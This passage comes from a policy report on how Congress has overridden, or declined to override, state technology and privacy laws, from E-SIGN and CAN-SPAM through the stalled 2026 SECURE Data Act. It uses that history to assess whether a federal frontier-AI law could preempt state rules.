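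In July 1999 the Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers that drafts model laws, approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and began asking state legislatures to adopt it. Congress passed its own law without waiting for the states. Senators had introduced a bill in March 1999, a House bill followed in May, and the president signed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act on 30 June 2000. The final votes were 87–0 in the Senate and 426–4 in the House.

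The act's main rule is that nobody may deny a contract or signature legal effect solely because it is electronic. A state can replace that rule with its own by adopting the uniform act as the commission approved it, or by writing different procedures that are consistent with the federal ones and don't favor a particular technology. The override therefore partly encouraged states to adopt a text that their own representatives had drafted. Every state except New York has since adopted a version of it, though many would probably have done so anyway.

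Congress also left whole areas to existing law. The federal rule doesn't apply to wills, adoption and divorce papers, court notices, or notices that a utility will cut off service or a lender will foreclose. Before a company can replace a legally required paper notice with an electronic one, the customer has to consent in a way that shows they can open the file. This was the easiest of the ceilings in the table to pass, and few people seem to have lost much by it. An AI bill that removes duties from large developers is likely to be harder to pass.

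### Spam and credit reporting: two deadlines on 1 January 2004

In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed two laws, 12 days apart, that overrode state consumer protections. In both cases, companies wanted to avoid a change due on 1 January.

On 23 September 2003, California Governor Gray Davis signed a law that banned unsolicited advertising email to or from California unless the recipient had agreed to it or already did business with the sender. Recipients could sue for $1,000 per message. Because senders can't easily tell which addresses belong to Californians, the law could have set the rule for email marketers nationwide.

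The federal CAN-SPAM Act instead lets a company send advertising to anyone until the recipient opts out, provided the message has accurate headers, a working unsubscribe option and a postal address. The Senate passed its version 97–0 on 22 October, a month after Davis signed the California law. The president signed the final text on 16 December, and it took effect on 1 January, the day California's ban would have started.

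California's spam law mainly gave Congress a deadline for legislation it was already considering. Members had introduced bills against spam since 1997, the House had passed one in 2000, and the bill that became CAN-SPAM was five months old when Governor Davis signed California's law. Swire gives more weight to a 1998 Washington State law, which that state's supreme court upheld in 2001. By 2003 more than 30 states had spam laws, and minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform later complained that CAN-SPAM had displaced strong laws in several states.

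The CAN-SPAM Act overrides only state law that "expressly regulates the use of electronic mail to send commercial messages", and it exempts state rules against falsity or deception in those messages. States also kept their general law on trespass, contracts, fraud and computer crime. State attorneys general and internet providers can enforce the act, but ordinary recipients can't sue under it.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 originally overrode little state law. Its preemption clause mainly protected credit bureaus against defamation suits. In 1996, after reform bills had failed in the two previous Congresses, lawmakers gave consumers new rights, such as a time limit for bureaus to investigate complaints. As part of the same deal, they barred the states from setting their own rules on certain topics, including notices to people refused credit, the duties of companies that supply information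 to credit bureaus, and the sharing of customer data among affiliated companies. Congress set the bar to expire on 1 January 2004.

State law otherwise remained in force unless it was inconsistent with the federal act. Congress also exempted some existing state laws by name, including Vermont's rules on sharing data with affiliates and the Massachusetts and California rules for companies that report to the bureaus.

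In August 2003, as the 1996 bars on state laws neared expiry, California passed a financial privacy law that gave lenders reason to worry, because it let customers stop a bank from sharing their information with many of its affiliates. Congress responded with the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act, which the president signed on 4 December. The act made the 1996 bars permanent and added others, and a federal appeals court later held that the federal credit-reporting law overrode part of California's statute. The act also gave consumers a free credit report every year and new protections against identity theft. Seven states that already required free reports could keep their own rules on how often people could get one.

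Lenders needed a new law before the expiry date, so consumer advocates could ask for new rights in return. But the states didn't get their authority back. Both temporary overrides in the table, on taxes and on credit reporting, became permanent.

### Children's online privacy

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It became law three months after the first bill was introduced, as part of the same 1998 appropriations act that included the tax moratorium. Few states had acted on the issue by then. The Federal Trade Commission had pushed for the law, telling Congress that June that many children's sites collected data without asking parents.

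Swire counts it as a preemptive law and understands that its preemption clause helped win broad support for the new rules. The clause forbids states to impose liability that is "inconsistent with the treatment of those activities or actions" under the act. Its effect on stricter state laws is unclear. Suppose a state required a parent's signature on paper where the federal rules accept an email and a follow-up call. A company could satisfy both by always getting the signature, so the state's rule is arguably consistent with the federal ones. But the state would be punishing companies for conduct that the federal rules permit, which could also be seen as inconsistent with them.

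The credit-reporting act's general clause on state law uses the same word, and lawyers usually read it there as allowing stricter state laws. If the word has that meaning in the children's act, that act would count as a floor, meaning a federal minimum that states can exceed.

Courts and regulators have settled only the easier questions about whether the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act overrides state law. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission objected when a judge suggested that the act might displace state protections for teenagers, whom it doesn't cover. In 2023 a federal appeals court, in *Jones v. Google*, let families sue under state law over the tracking of children on YouTube, because a state law that forbids the same conduct as the federal rules isn't inconsistent with them. Neither dispute involved a state rule that demanded more than the federal one for children under 13.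 The act is therefore best counted as neither preemptive nor non-preemptive. Of the 12 subjects, classifying it would raise either the number of overrides from five to six or the number of non-preemptive subjects from six to seven.

### Laws that left stricter state rules in force

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 extended the federal wiretapping rules to email and other data. Federal law lets one party to a call record it, but it does not override the laws of California and several other states, which require everyone's consent.

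The video privacy law of 1988 bars video stores from disclosing customers' rental records. In 1987 a Washington weekly had printed a list of films rented by Robert Bork, then a Supreme Court nominee, and Congress passed the law in response. The law's preemption clause overrides only state laws that require disclosures it forbids, so the law sets a floor, and states can add stricter protections.

In the late 1990s the Clinton administration argued that privacy laws protect individual rights, and that states should be free to give their residents more of them. Congress took this approach to health and financial records, but both of the acts it passed also override some state laws. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 gave Congress three years to pass a medical privacy law and told the Department of Health and Human Services to write rules if Congress didn't. Congress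 missed the deadline, and in 2000 the department issued rules that leave stricter state privacy laws in force. The same act generally overrides contrary state rules on the format of electronic insurance claims. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 lets states protect bank customers' data more strictly than it does, but it overrides state restrictions on banks that want to sell insurance.

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them, and preserves state laws that offer equal or greater protection. Congress took 12 years to pass it, even though it didn't cap state protections and almost nobody voted against it. The Senate passed earlier versions unanimously in 2003 and 2005, but the House didn't vote on either. The final version passed 95–0 in the Senate and 414–1 in the House.

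The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. It has no clause on state law, so the many state statutes on the subject remain valid unless a court finds a conflict. As of August 2026, it was the only enacted bill in the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of AI bills by the law firm Steptoe. The Act places no duties on developers of frontier models.

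Swire concluded in 2019 that preemption had become more common over time, and his examples support this up to 2003. None of the eight older privacy laws he names, all passed before 1996, overrode stricter state rules. Between 1996 and 2003 Congress passed six more, counting the two rounds of credit-reporting changes separately, and by his reading four of them overrode stricter state rules. The later laws on genetic information and intimate images did not, which makes the total four of eight since 1996. These numbers are too small to show more than that such overrides were absent from the older laws and became common afterward.

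### Removed ceilings and ceilings nobody proposed

If a technology law has no provision barring stricter state laws, Congress may have removed one before passage, or the bill may never have included one. The difference matters a great deal for an AI bill. If Congress often removed such provisions and passed the rest of the bill, supporters of federal safety rules could expect to get those rules even if they lost the fight over state law.

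None of the six non-preemptive subjects offers a clear case of Congress removing an override from a bill before enacting it. The best-known versions of the bills on communications, video rentals, genetic information and intimate images didn't contain a ceiling on state protections. Preemption was disputed in the financial privacy bill, and in the final negotiations Senator Paul Sarbanes of Maryland secured the language protecting stricter state laws. That added a guarantee for the states, which isn't quite the same as deleting an override that one chamber had passed. A full search of drafts and committee amendments might turn up an example.

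The clauses overriding state law that Congress is known to have removed were in bills with many other reasons to pass, such as the 2005 energy act and the 2025 budget bill, which lost its moratorium on state AI laws. The budget bill contained no safety duties for AI developers, so without the moratorium nothing in it could be called a frontier-AI statute. Large bills that pick up an override are fairly often enacted without it, but this list contains no good precedent for that happening to a bill whose whole purpose is to regulate a technology.

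### Stablecoins in 2025 and the crypto market bill in 2026

The current Congress overrode state technology law when it passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins. Until then, states had largely handled oversight, and most issuers had operated under state money transmission laws, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *GENIUS Act Ushers in Comprehensive Federal Regulation of Payment Stablecoins*. A company that wanted to operate nationally needed licenses in nearly every state.

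Members of Congress had introduced stablecoin bills since 2020, but the U.S. Senate's *GENIUS Act* (2025) moved quickly. A draft appeared in February 2025, and the version that became law followed on 1 May. According to a bill summary by IFEBP, an association for employee benefit plans, the Senate passed the act on 17 June, the House passed it on 17 July, and it became law the next day. Two weeks after passing the act, the Senate also struck out the AI moratorium.

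The text, U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 27*, treats state law in several different ways.

- For an issuer that federal regulators have approved, the act overrides any state requirement for a charter, license or other permission to do business.
- An issuer with no more than $10 billion in stablecoins outstanding may choose state regulation instead, if the state's rules are "substantially similar" to the federal ones. A committee of the treasury secretary and the heads of two banking agencies decides whether they are, and must approve rules that meet or exceed the federal standards.
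- An issuer licensed in one approved state can operate in the others without a license from each. Their remaining laws apply to it only as far as they would apply to a federally approved issuer.
- Apart from licensing, the act leaves state consumer protection law in place, including the right to sue under it.

State-regulated stablecoin issuers that grow past $10 billion have 360 days to come under joint federal and state supervision, stop issuing new coins or obtain a waiver. The Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026) adds that federal regulators can act against a state-regulated issuer in "unusual and exigent circumstances".

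By the definitions used here, the act was enacted intact, because states can no longer impose their own licensing conditions, even stricter ones, on a federally approved issuer. States lost the power to block national companies, but they kept their fraud and consumer laws and gained the chance to license companies to operate nationwide. The 2025 AI moratorium offered states no comparable concessions.

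The Clarity Act, which was supposed to follow, would divide oversight of the rest of the crypto market between the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. It would also override state law by making digital commodities "covered securities", as the law firm Quinn Emanuel points out. Congress created that category in 1996 so that companies selling nationally traded stocks wouldn't have to register them state by state. Another firm, Troutman (2025), says the House bill would preempt state registration requirements for digital commodities.

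The association of state securities regulators, NASAA (2026), urged senators to vote against the bill unless they changed the text. It proposed a broad savings clause stating that nothing in the act would "prohibit or limit" state enforcement. It also warned that the bill's provisions on the Securities and Exchange Commission's authority could extend preemption further than Congress intended. The Senate Banking Committee approved the bill on 14 May 2026, and NASAA said it was disappointed.

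The House passed its version of the CLARITY Act in July 2025. On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49–50 on taking up its own version, short of the 60 votes needed, with every Democrat and four Republicans opposed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026) reported on 12 November that senators had still not voted on final passage. The bill will expire on 3 January unless the Senate returns to it.

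Preemption was one of several objections to the crypto bill, and it doesn't seem to have been the main one. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that opponents thought the rules too lenient and disliked giving most of the oversight to the smaller agency. Shadow SEC (2026), a group of securities-law scholars, criticized that agency's lack of staff and the bill's weak ethics provisions, including its failure to address payments to President Trump's relatives. Adding a savings clause probably wouldn't have been enough to win the missing 11 votes.

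### Narrow and comprehensive laws

American privacy law consists mostly of separate statutes for particular kinds of records or companies, while the European Union has long had general laws covering personal data across the economy. Schwartz (2009), in *Preemption and Privacy*, calls these approaches sectoral and omnibus. Technology laws in general can be divided in a similar way, into narrow laws that deal with one practice, product or kind of record, and comprehensive laws that govern a whole industry or an activity that most businesses engage in.

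Every law in the table is narrow or, at most, covers a single sector. The provisions that override state law are narrower still, covering taxes on internet access, the form of a signature, email advertising, specified topics in credit reporting, and licenses for stablecoin issuers. Swire contrasts the spam act with a general privacy bill, which could affect the use of personal information in almost any commercial activity. Such a bill would affect far more state law, and it would be much harder to write a clause that overrode only the intended laws.

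Drafters can reduce the problem by keeping state law in force by default and listing the topics on which states may not act, as the credit-reporting act does. States then keep power over any subject the drafter forgets. A privacy bill that the chipmaker Intel drafted instead overrode state privacy law in general and listed exceptions. The IAPP's *US federal privacy preemption part 2* finds 13 issues in that bill. Under this method states may lose power over a forgotten subject, so every group that relies on a state law has a reason to read the bill closely and ask for an exception.

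The same Congress passed a narrow stablecoin bill and stalled on a 600-page bill covering the wider crypto market. This one comparison can't isolate the effect of breadth, because the bills also differed in which agency gained power, how lenient their critics thought them, and how closely they were tied to the president's family business by the time of the vote.

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a federal frontier-AI statute would have narrower rules than most of the laws in the table. It could still override many state laws, depending on its preemption clause. A clause limited to state rules on training and testing those models would displace three recent state laws and parts of a few others. The 2025 moratorium would have reached much further, to state rules on hiring, lending, housing and chatbots for children. Congress has never enacted an override that broad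 for any technology in the table.

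## Comprehensive privacy and data-security bills that failed

Congress has come closest to an override that broad in bills on personal data. Since about 2000, members have repeatedly proposed national rules on how businesses use and protect people's information, usually in place of state law, but none of the general bills has become law. They are the nearest precedent for a comprehensive AI law because they would have applied to most of the economy, they went to the committees that now handle AI, and negotiators could not agree on whether states could set stricter rules or whether individuals could sue.

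### Breach notification, 2005–2018

In February 2005 ChoicePoint, which compiled and sold files on American consumers, admitted that it had sold personal data to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. It first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, because only California required companies to notify people whose data they had lost. After officials in other states protested, ChoicePoint notified roughly 110,000 more people elsewhere.

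Congress took up the subject within weeks and was still considering it 13 years later. By then every state had passed its own law.

| Congress | Furthest that a breach-notification bill got | States with a law by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 109th (2005–2006) | Committees in both chambers approved rival bills | About 34 |
| 110th (2007–2008) | A Senate committee approved two bills | 44 |
| 111th (2009–2010) | The House passed a bill | 46 |
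| 112th (2011–2012) | A Senate committee approved three bills | 46 |
| 113th (2013–2014) | No committee approval | 47 |
| 114th (2015–2016) | Two House committees approved rival bills | 47 |
| 115th (2017–2018) | A House committee approved a bill for financial firms | 50 |

The House passed one such bill, the Data Accountability and Trust Act, by voice vote in December 2009. It would have overridden state laws that expressly required security practices similar to its own or notice of a breach, but not state law on trespass, contracts, injuries or fraud. The Senate Judiciary Committee had approved two different bills a month earlier, and the full Senate voted on none of the three.

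Most of the leading bills, whichever party sponsored them, would have barred states from setting stricter notification rules, so both parties were willing to override state law at least on that point. They disagreed about how likely harm had to be before a company had to notify anyone, and about whether to override state security standards too. The commerce, banking and judiciary committees each claimed jurisdiction and wrote their own versions, which party leaders never merged, and no single vote or decision killed the bills.

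Objections to preemption grew over time. In April 2015 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a data-breach bill 29–20, but Democrats objected that it would replace stronger state laws. In July, 47 state attorneys general urged Congress to leave those laws in place. Even after the 2017 theft of data on more than 140 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, no breach bill reached the floor.

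As more states passed breach-notice laws, a federal law barring stricter state rules would have helped fewer people and could have weakened protections for more. In March 2005, such a law would have given residents of 49 states a new right to notice. Only Californians, about an eighth of the population, would have risked getting a weaker right than they already had. In late 2018, the same law would have given almost nobody a new right, and residents of the stricter states could have lost short deadlines, broader definitions of personal data, or notice of breaches that a company considered harmless. The main remaining benefit would have been simpler compliance for companies, many of which had already built their procedures around the strictest states' laws.

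Chance does not easily explain this record. Committees approved breach bills in six of the seven Congresses. If each attempt had the 29% success rate of 1999–2000, all six would fail about 13% of the time (0.71 to the sixth power). This assumes that the attempts were independent, but the same committees were often repeating the same argument.

### General privacy bills before 2018

A general privacy law would govern how most businesses collect, use and sell personal data, as well as what they must do after losing it. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, which had previously preferred to let companies regulate themselves, asked Congress for a law on online privacy. The following year the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, warned a Senate committee that without a law the country could drift into "a world of privacy notices and warning labels". EPIC's director,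 Alan Butler, quoted that warning to another Senate panel in 2025 (*Statement of Alan Butler*).

In May 2002, the Senate Commerce Committee voted 15 to 8 to approve a general privacy bill sponsored by its chair, Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat. The bill would have required companies to get consent before collecting sensitive data online, such as medical or financial details, and to let people opt out of other uses. It would have overridden state internet-privacy laws and, in return, let people sue over the misuse of sensitive data. Negotiators returned to much the same exchange 20 years later. Business groups opposed Hollings's bill, and it never got a floor vote. He lost the chair after Republicans won the Senate that November.

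In the House, Representative Cliff Stearns, a Florida Republican, introduced bills in 2002, 2003 and 2005 that also covered data collected offline. They would have overridden state law and would not have let individuals sue. No committee voted on them.

Interest revived around 2010, as companies began tracking people across websites to sell advertising. In July 2010 Representative Bobby Rush, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill that would have overridden state law and given people a limited right to sue. In 2011 Senators John Kerry and John McCain proposed a "commercial privacy bill of rights" that would also have overridden state law, but only officials could have enforced it. The Obama administration published its own draft in February 2015, which would have overridden state rules on handling personal data, with a list of exceptions. Consumer groups called it too weak, and industry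 groups called it too burdensome. None of these proposals got a committee vote either.

No state had a general privacy law during those years, so the overrides would have displaced little beyond narrow rules, such as California's requirement to post a privacy policy. That removed one source of opposition to the bills, but it may also have reduced support for them, because companies had no general state laws to escape and so had little reason to accept federal duties.

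### California's law and the rival Senate bills

California passed the first general state privacy law in June 2018, after a real-estate developer paid for a campaign to put a similar measure on the ballot. Its voters strengthened the law in 2020 and created an agency to enforce it. A federal law that overrode California's could now free companies from its requirements and take protections away from Californians.

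Republican Roger Wicker, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, tried to write a bill together, but by the end of 2019 they had published separate ones. Cantwell's allowed states to pass stricter laws and let individuals sue, while Wicker's barred stricter state laws and left enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. The committee did not vote on either bill.

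Cameron Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution and the senator's brother, sought a compromise. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round of federal privacy*, recalls sorting the disputes in 2019 by how complicated and contested they were. He put preemption and private lawsuits among the "endgame issues". Existing laws offered plenty of models for settling each one, but doing so required a political choice that nobody would make until the rest of the bill was finished. In 2020 he and his colleagues proposed that Congress override most general state privacy law in exchange for strong individual protections, including some way to seek redress for serious injuries.

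### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022

Talks resumed in early 2022. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, privately agreed on a bill that borrowed civil-rights language from House Republican staff. They never published it, but Kerry (2024), in *Is there hope for privacy legislation in this Congress?*, credits it with showing that the parties could agree. The chairs and senior minority members of the House and Senate commerce committees then began negotiating. Wicker reached a deal with Frank Pallone, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, its senior Republican. Cantwell, who by then chaired the Senate committee, did not join them.

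The American Data Privacy and Protection Act closely followed the trade that Kerry described. It would have let companies collect and use only the data they reasonably needed to provide what a person asked for, or for purposes listed in the bill. It would also have banned discriminatory uses of personal data, required companies to evaluate algorithms that affected important decisions, and let people sue for actual damages over some violations. In exchange, Democrats accepted that the bill would override much of state privacy law.

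Sponsors introduced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act on 21 June 2022. A subcommittee approved it two days later, and the full Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53–2 on 20 July. Both opponents were California Democrats. One, Anna Eshoo, had offered an amendment to let states enact stronger protections than the bill's, and only Californians voted for it. Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, called the amendment "a poison pill" because Republicans would have abandoned the bill.

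California's privacy agency voted to oppose the bill and called it a "Trojan horse". The governor, the attorney general and the speaker of the state assembly also lobbied Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, who represented San Francisco. Pelosi said that the bill "must continue to protect Californians" and that states had to be free to respond to new technology. She never scheduled a vote, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2023.

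California's claim that its law was stronger than the federal bill had little support outside the state, according to Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?*. Three advocacy groups compared the two on 25 points and judged the federal bill stronger on 14, the state law stronger on two, and the rest about equal. All three groups had worked on the bill, and a tally like that gives a minor definition as much weight as the right to sue. But 48 civil-rights and consumer groups also asked Pelosi to hold a vote, and they had no obvious reason to prefer a weak law.

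California had a better argument about the future, because its agency could update many of the rules by regulation, while Congress might not return to the subject for decades. Brookings conceded that the state law might adapt better, and suggested giving federal regulators a few more specific rulemaking powers. That might have helped with new technology, but Californians would still have lost the power to decide for themselves.

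The House didn't vote on the bill because of Pelosi's decision, but the bill might still have failed if it had. Kerry reports that influential California members were ready to defy her if it reached the floor, so it probably would have passed the House. It would then have needed support from Cantwell, who still wanted changes, and from 60 senators in the last weeks of a Congress.

### How the 2022 preemption clause worked

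The clause barred states from keeping or adopting any law "covered by the provisions of" the federal act or its regulations. The Supreme Court had interpreted similar wording in a 1993 case about a driver killed by a train at a Georgia crossing. A federal statute let states regulate railroad safety until a federal rule covered the subject, and the Court held that to cover a subject, a rule had to "substantially subsume" it, not merely touch on it. The driver's widow argued that the train had been going too fast and that the crossing lacked proper warnings. The Court blocked the speed claim because federal rules set a limit for that track, but it allowed the warnings claim because no federal rule that applied there determined which devices the crossing needed.

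Under the privacy bill, a court would have had to find the federal provision closest to the state rule and decide whether that provision subsumed the rule's subject. If it did, the bill would have preempted the state rule, unless the rule belonged to one of more than a dozen kinds of state law that the bill preserved.

| State rule | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's right to stop the sale of one's data, with its "do not sell" button | Displaced | The bill had its own opt-outs |
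| Rights to see, correct, delete or move one's data | Displaced | The bill had matching rights |
| General bans on unfair or deceptive business practices | Kept | Saved |
| Civil-rights laws | Kept | Saved |
| Breach-notification laws | Kept | Saved |
| Illinois's law on fingerprints and face scans | Kept | Saved by name |
| California's design rules for children's online services | Unclear | The bill's rules on children might not have subsumed them |

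The bill also authorized California's privacy agency to enforce the federal rules in the same way as its own, but the agency would have lost much of its power to write new rules.

The bill's supporters argued that a floor would be harder to apply, because someone would have to decide whether a state law was stronger overall when it was stricter on some points and looser on others. Brookings quotes a former consumer-protection chief at the Federal Trade Commission who had administered such a test for financial privacy and thought it could be "unmanageable in practice". Under the "covered by" test, judges don't have to rank the laws, but they still have to decide how broadly to define a subject, and a company and a state attorney general would rarely agree on that. For example, the California design rules would be preempted if the subject is children's privacy, but may well survive if it is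 the design of apps that children use.

### The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024

Republicans took the House in the 2022 elections, and McMorris Rodgers and Pallone swapped roles on the committee. In April 2024, McMorris Rodgers and Cantwell unexpectedly published a new version, the American Privacy Rights Act. This time Cantwell took part, but the other two committee leaders did not. Ted Cruz, who had succeeded Wicker as the senior Republican on Senate Commerce, opposed letting individuals sue.

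The preemption clause would again have overridden state laws on the subjects the bill covered, while preserving a long list of others. A subcommittee approved the bill on 23 May. Before the full committee's markup, planned for 27 June, McMorris Rodgers dropped the civil-rights section to satisfy some Republicans, and many of the advocacy groups and Democrats who had supported the bill abandoned it. House Republican leaders had meanwhile indicated that they wouldn't bring it to the floor. According to Kerry, Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise reportedly warned McMorris Rodgers not to hold the markup. She canceled it, and the bill went no further.

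The two bills had similar clauses on state law but failed for different reasons. In 2022 a Democratic speaker objected to the loss of state protections. In 2024 Republicans objected to new lawsuits and civil-rights rules, and the bill lost its other supporters because of concessions made to them. Kerry says preemption and private suits ended both bills, but that explanation fits the first bill better than the second.

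### The SECURE Data Act of 2026

House Republicans started again in February 2025 with a working group that had no Democrats. They consulted companies and other interested groups for more than a year (Duball, *US Republicans introduce latest comprehensive privacy legislation*). In September 2025, *US Federal Privacy Legislation Tracker* (Fazlioglu, 2025) still listed no comprehensive privacy bill in the current Congress.

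Representative John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced the SECURE Data Act, H.R. 8413, on 21 April 2026. The bill had eight co-sponsors, all Republicans (U.S. Congress, *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act*, 2026). It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Judiciary Committee.

The bill would let people see, correct, delete and move their data, and opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and some automated decisions. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. Individuals couldn't sue under it. The preemption clause covers any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", wording that courts have read far more broadly than "covered by". *The SECURE Data Act*, an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss, warns that the clause could also override court-made law, including lawsuits over a company's failure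 to secure its data.

Pallone called the clause "sweeping" at a hearing on 3 June, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). He said it would invalidate state laws on wiretapping, robocalls, breach notification, civil rights and children's safety online. The 2022 bill had expressly preserved the first four. If he is right, a bill meant to regulate ordinary data collection would also override the breach-notification laws that all 50 states passed while Congress failed to agree on a federal one.

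#### The case for the bill

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favors light regulation, argues that the bill copies rules that states of both parties have already tested. Most state laws also let companies collect what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for purposes they disclose, and nearly all leave enforcement to officials. ITIF's *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) argues that the stricter limits and private lawsuits in the 2022 and 2024 bills would have burdened useful services. It also objects to the lists of state laws that those bills exempted from preemption, which it thinks defeated the purpose of a single national standard. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* likewise treats strong preemption as a requirement for any national law.

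ITIF's *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work* also argues that neither party gains by waiting, because Republicans can't pass a privacy law without Democratic votes and Democrats couldn't pass one alone even with a majority. The paper is right about the votes, since a bill needs 60 in the Senate. But the argument is awkward to make in support of a bill that one party wrote alone.

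#### The case against it

EPIC disliked the preemption clauses in the 2022 and 2024 bills but supported both bills because it thought their rules were mostly stronger than the states'. Its deputy director, Fitzgerald, told the June hearing that the SECURE Data Act would be worse than no federal law (*Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*). She argued that a company that limits itself to the purposes it discloses can disclose more purposes, and that people have no real choice when they have to accept a long privacy policy to see a child's soccer schedule.

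Fitzgerald lists what residents of particular states would lose under the bill. Twelve states require companies to honor a browser setting that opts a person out of data sales everywhere at once, but the bill calls only for a report on the idea within three years. Nineteen of the 22 states with general privacy laws make companies assess the risks of some data processing, which the bill doesn't require. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data, and Oregon, Virginia and Connecticut ban the sale of some kinds.

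Some of Fitzgerald's claims go too far. She testified that the bill sets a weaker standard than the weakest state law, but later said it is weaker than nearly all of them. The bill is stricter than most state laws on a few subjects. For example, it requires a parent's consent before a company processes a young teenager's data, and it makes companies disclose whether they send data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. She also names the Fair Credit Reporting Act among federal laws that let states go further, but since 1996 that act has barred them from doing so on certain topics. Fitzgerald says a company would have 45 days to fix a violation before officials could act, while ITIF says 180.

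Her specific examples are harder to answer. ITIF is right that many state laws resemble the bill, which limits what people in those states would lose. But states keep amending their laws. Industry groups promoted Virginia's 2021 statute across the country as the template, and even Virginia now bans some data sales, a ban the bill would probably override.

#### From hearing to stalemate

More states have had a general privacy law to lose with each federal attempt: five in late 2022, 14 by March 2024 and 22 by June 2026. More state laws make companies keener on a single national rule but also give more members of Congress a home-state law to defend, as Kerry predicted. In 2022 Colorado's attorney general was willing to accept a federal override if the federal protections were at least as strong as Colorado's, but the 2026 bill doesn't offer protections that strong.

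Committee Republicans were not fully united either. At the June hearing, Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to ask permission before sharing anyone's data, but the bill mostly relies on people to opt out. Cliff Bentz of Oregon doubted that consent means much online, because he clicks "yes" without reading.

The committee had set no markup date after the hearing, according to the legislative news service Legis1. At the end of August, LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) showed that the SECURE Data Act had 11 Republican sponsors, no Democratic sponsors, and no official action since its referral in April. On 21 October, a compliance company's survey, Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), found three competing proposals for a general privacy law but still no such law in place. No committee approval has come to light since, so this report counts the bill as stalled as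 of early December.

Kerry thought a change in party control after the November elections might push both sides to settle before the new Congress arrived, though he noted that similar incentives had not led to a deal in 2022 or 2024. Congress did pass two of the 49 privacy proposals in the survey, but both were narrow. They were the TAKE IT DOWN Act and a law that restricts credit bureaus from selling mortgage applicants' details.

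### Counting the failed Congresses

The count of failures includes any bill that would have set privacy rules for businesses across many industries, even if it covered only data collected online. The table gives one leading bill from each Congress since 1999.

| Congress | General privacy bill | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| 106th (1999–2000) | Online Privacy Protection Act | Hearing |
| 107th (2001–2002) | Online Personal Privacy Act (Hollings) | Committee approval |
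| 108th (2003–2004) | Consumer Privacy Protection Act (Stearns) | Introduced |
| 109th (2005–2006) | Consumer Privacy Protection Act (Stearns) | Introduced |
| 110th (2007–2008) | No prominent bill | – |
| 111th (2009–2010) | BEST PRACTICES Act (Rush) | Hearing |
| 112th (2011–2012) | Commercial Privacy Bill of Rights Act (Kerry and McCain) | Introduced |
| 113th (2013–2014) | Commercial Privacy Bill of Rights Act (Menendez) | Introduced |
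| 114th (2015–2016) | Commercial Privacy Bill of Rights Act (Menendez) | Introduced |
| 115th (2017–2018) | Information Transparency and Personal Data Control Act | Introduced |
| 116th (2019–2020) | Rival bills by Cantwell and Wicker | Introduced |
| 117th (2021–2022) | American Data Privacy and Protection Act | Committee approval |
| 118th (2023–2024) | American Privacy Rights Act | Subcommittee approval |
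| 119th (2025–2026) | SECURE Data Act | Hearing; still pending |

Of the 13 Congresses that have ended since January 1999, 12 had a general privacy bill and none enacted one. Neither chamber has held a floor vote on any of these bills. Full committees approved only two, in 2002 and 2022, which is strong evidence that general privacy bills rarely get out of committee. The record is weak evidence about what happens to them afterward, because at a 29% success rate after committee approval, two bills would both fail about half the time.

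The number of failures depends on the year the count starts. Counting from 2001, which leaves out the earliest internet bills, gives 11 failures in 12 Congresses. Counting from 2009, when interest revived, gives eight in eight. Counting from 2019, when the first Congress after California passed its law began, gives three in three. Counting from 1975, when Representatives Ed Koch and Barry Goldwater Jr. proposed extending federal privacy rules to private business, gives 25 completed Congresses without a general law, but that period includes long stretches when hardly anyone in Congress was trying to pass one. If the SECURE Data Act lapses on 3 January, each of these counts will rise by one.

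## Whether preemption stops bills or helps them pass

Most of the failed privacy bills would have barred stricter state laws, but that doesn't prove that preemption made them fail. Congress overrode state rules on spam and credit reporting partly because companies badly wanted to escape those rules. Preemption may lose a bill more votes than it wins, or it may be the reason industry accepts a federal law at all.

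### The argument that no version can pass

The pessimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A bill can become law only with votes from both parties.
2. Most Democrats and some Republicans will oppose any bill with a ceiling.
3. Industry and its allies in Congress will block any bill without one.
4. So no version of the bill can pass.

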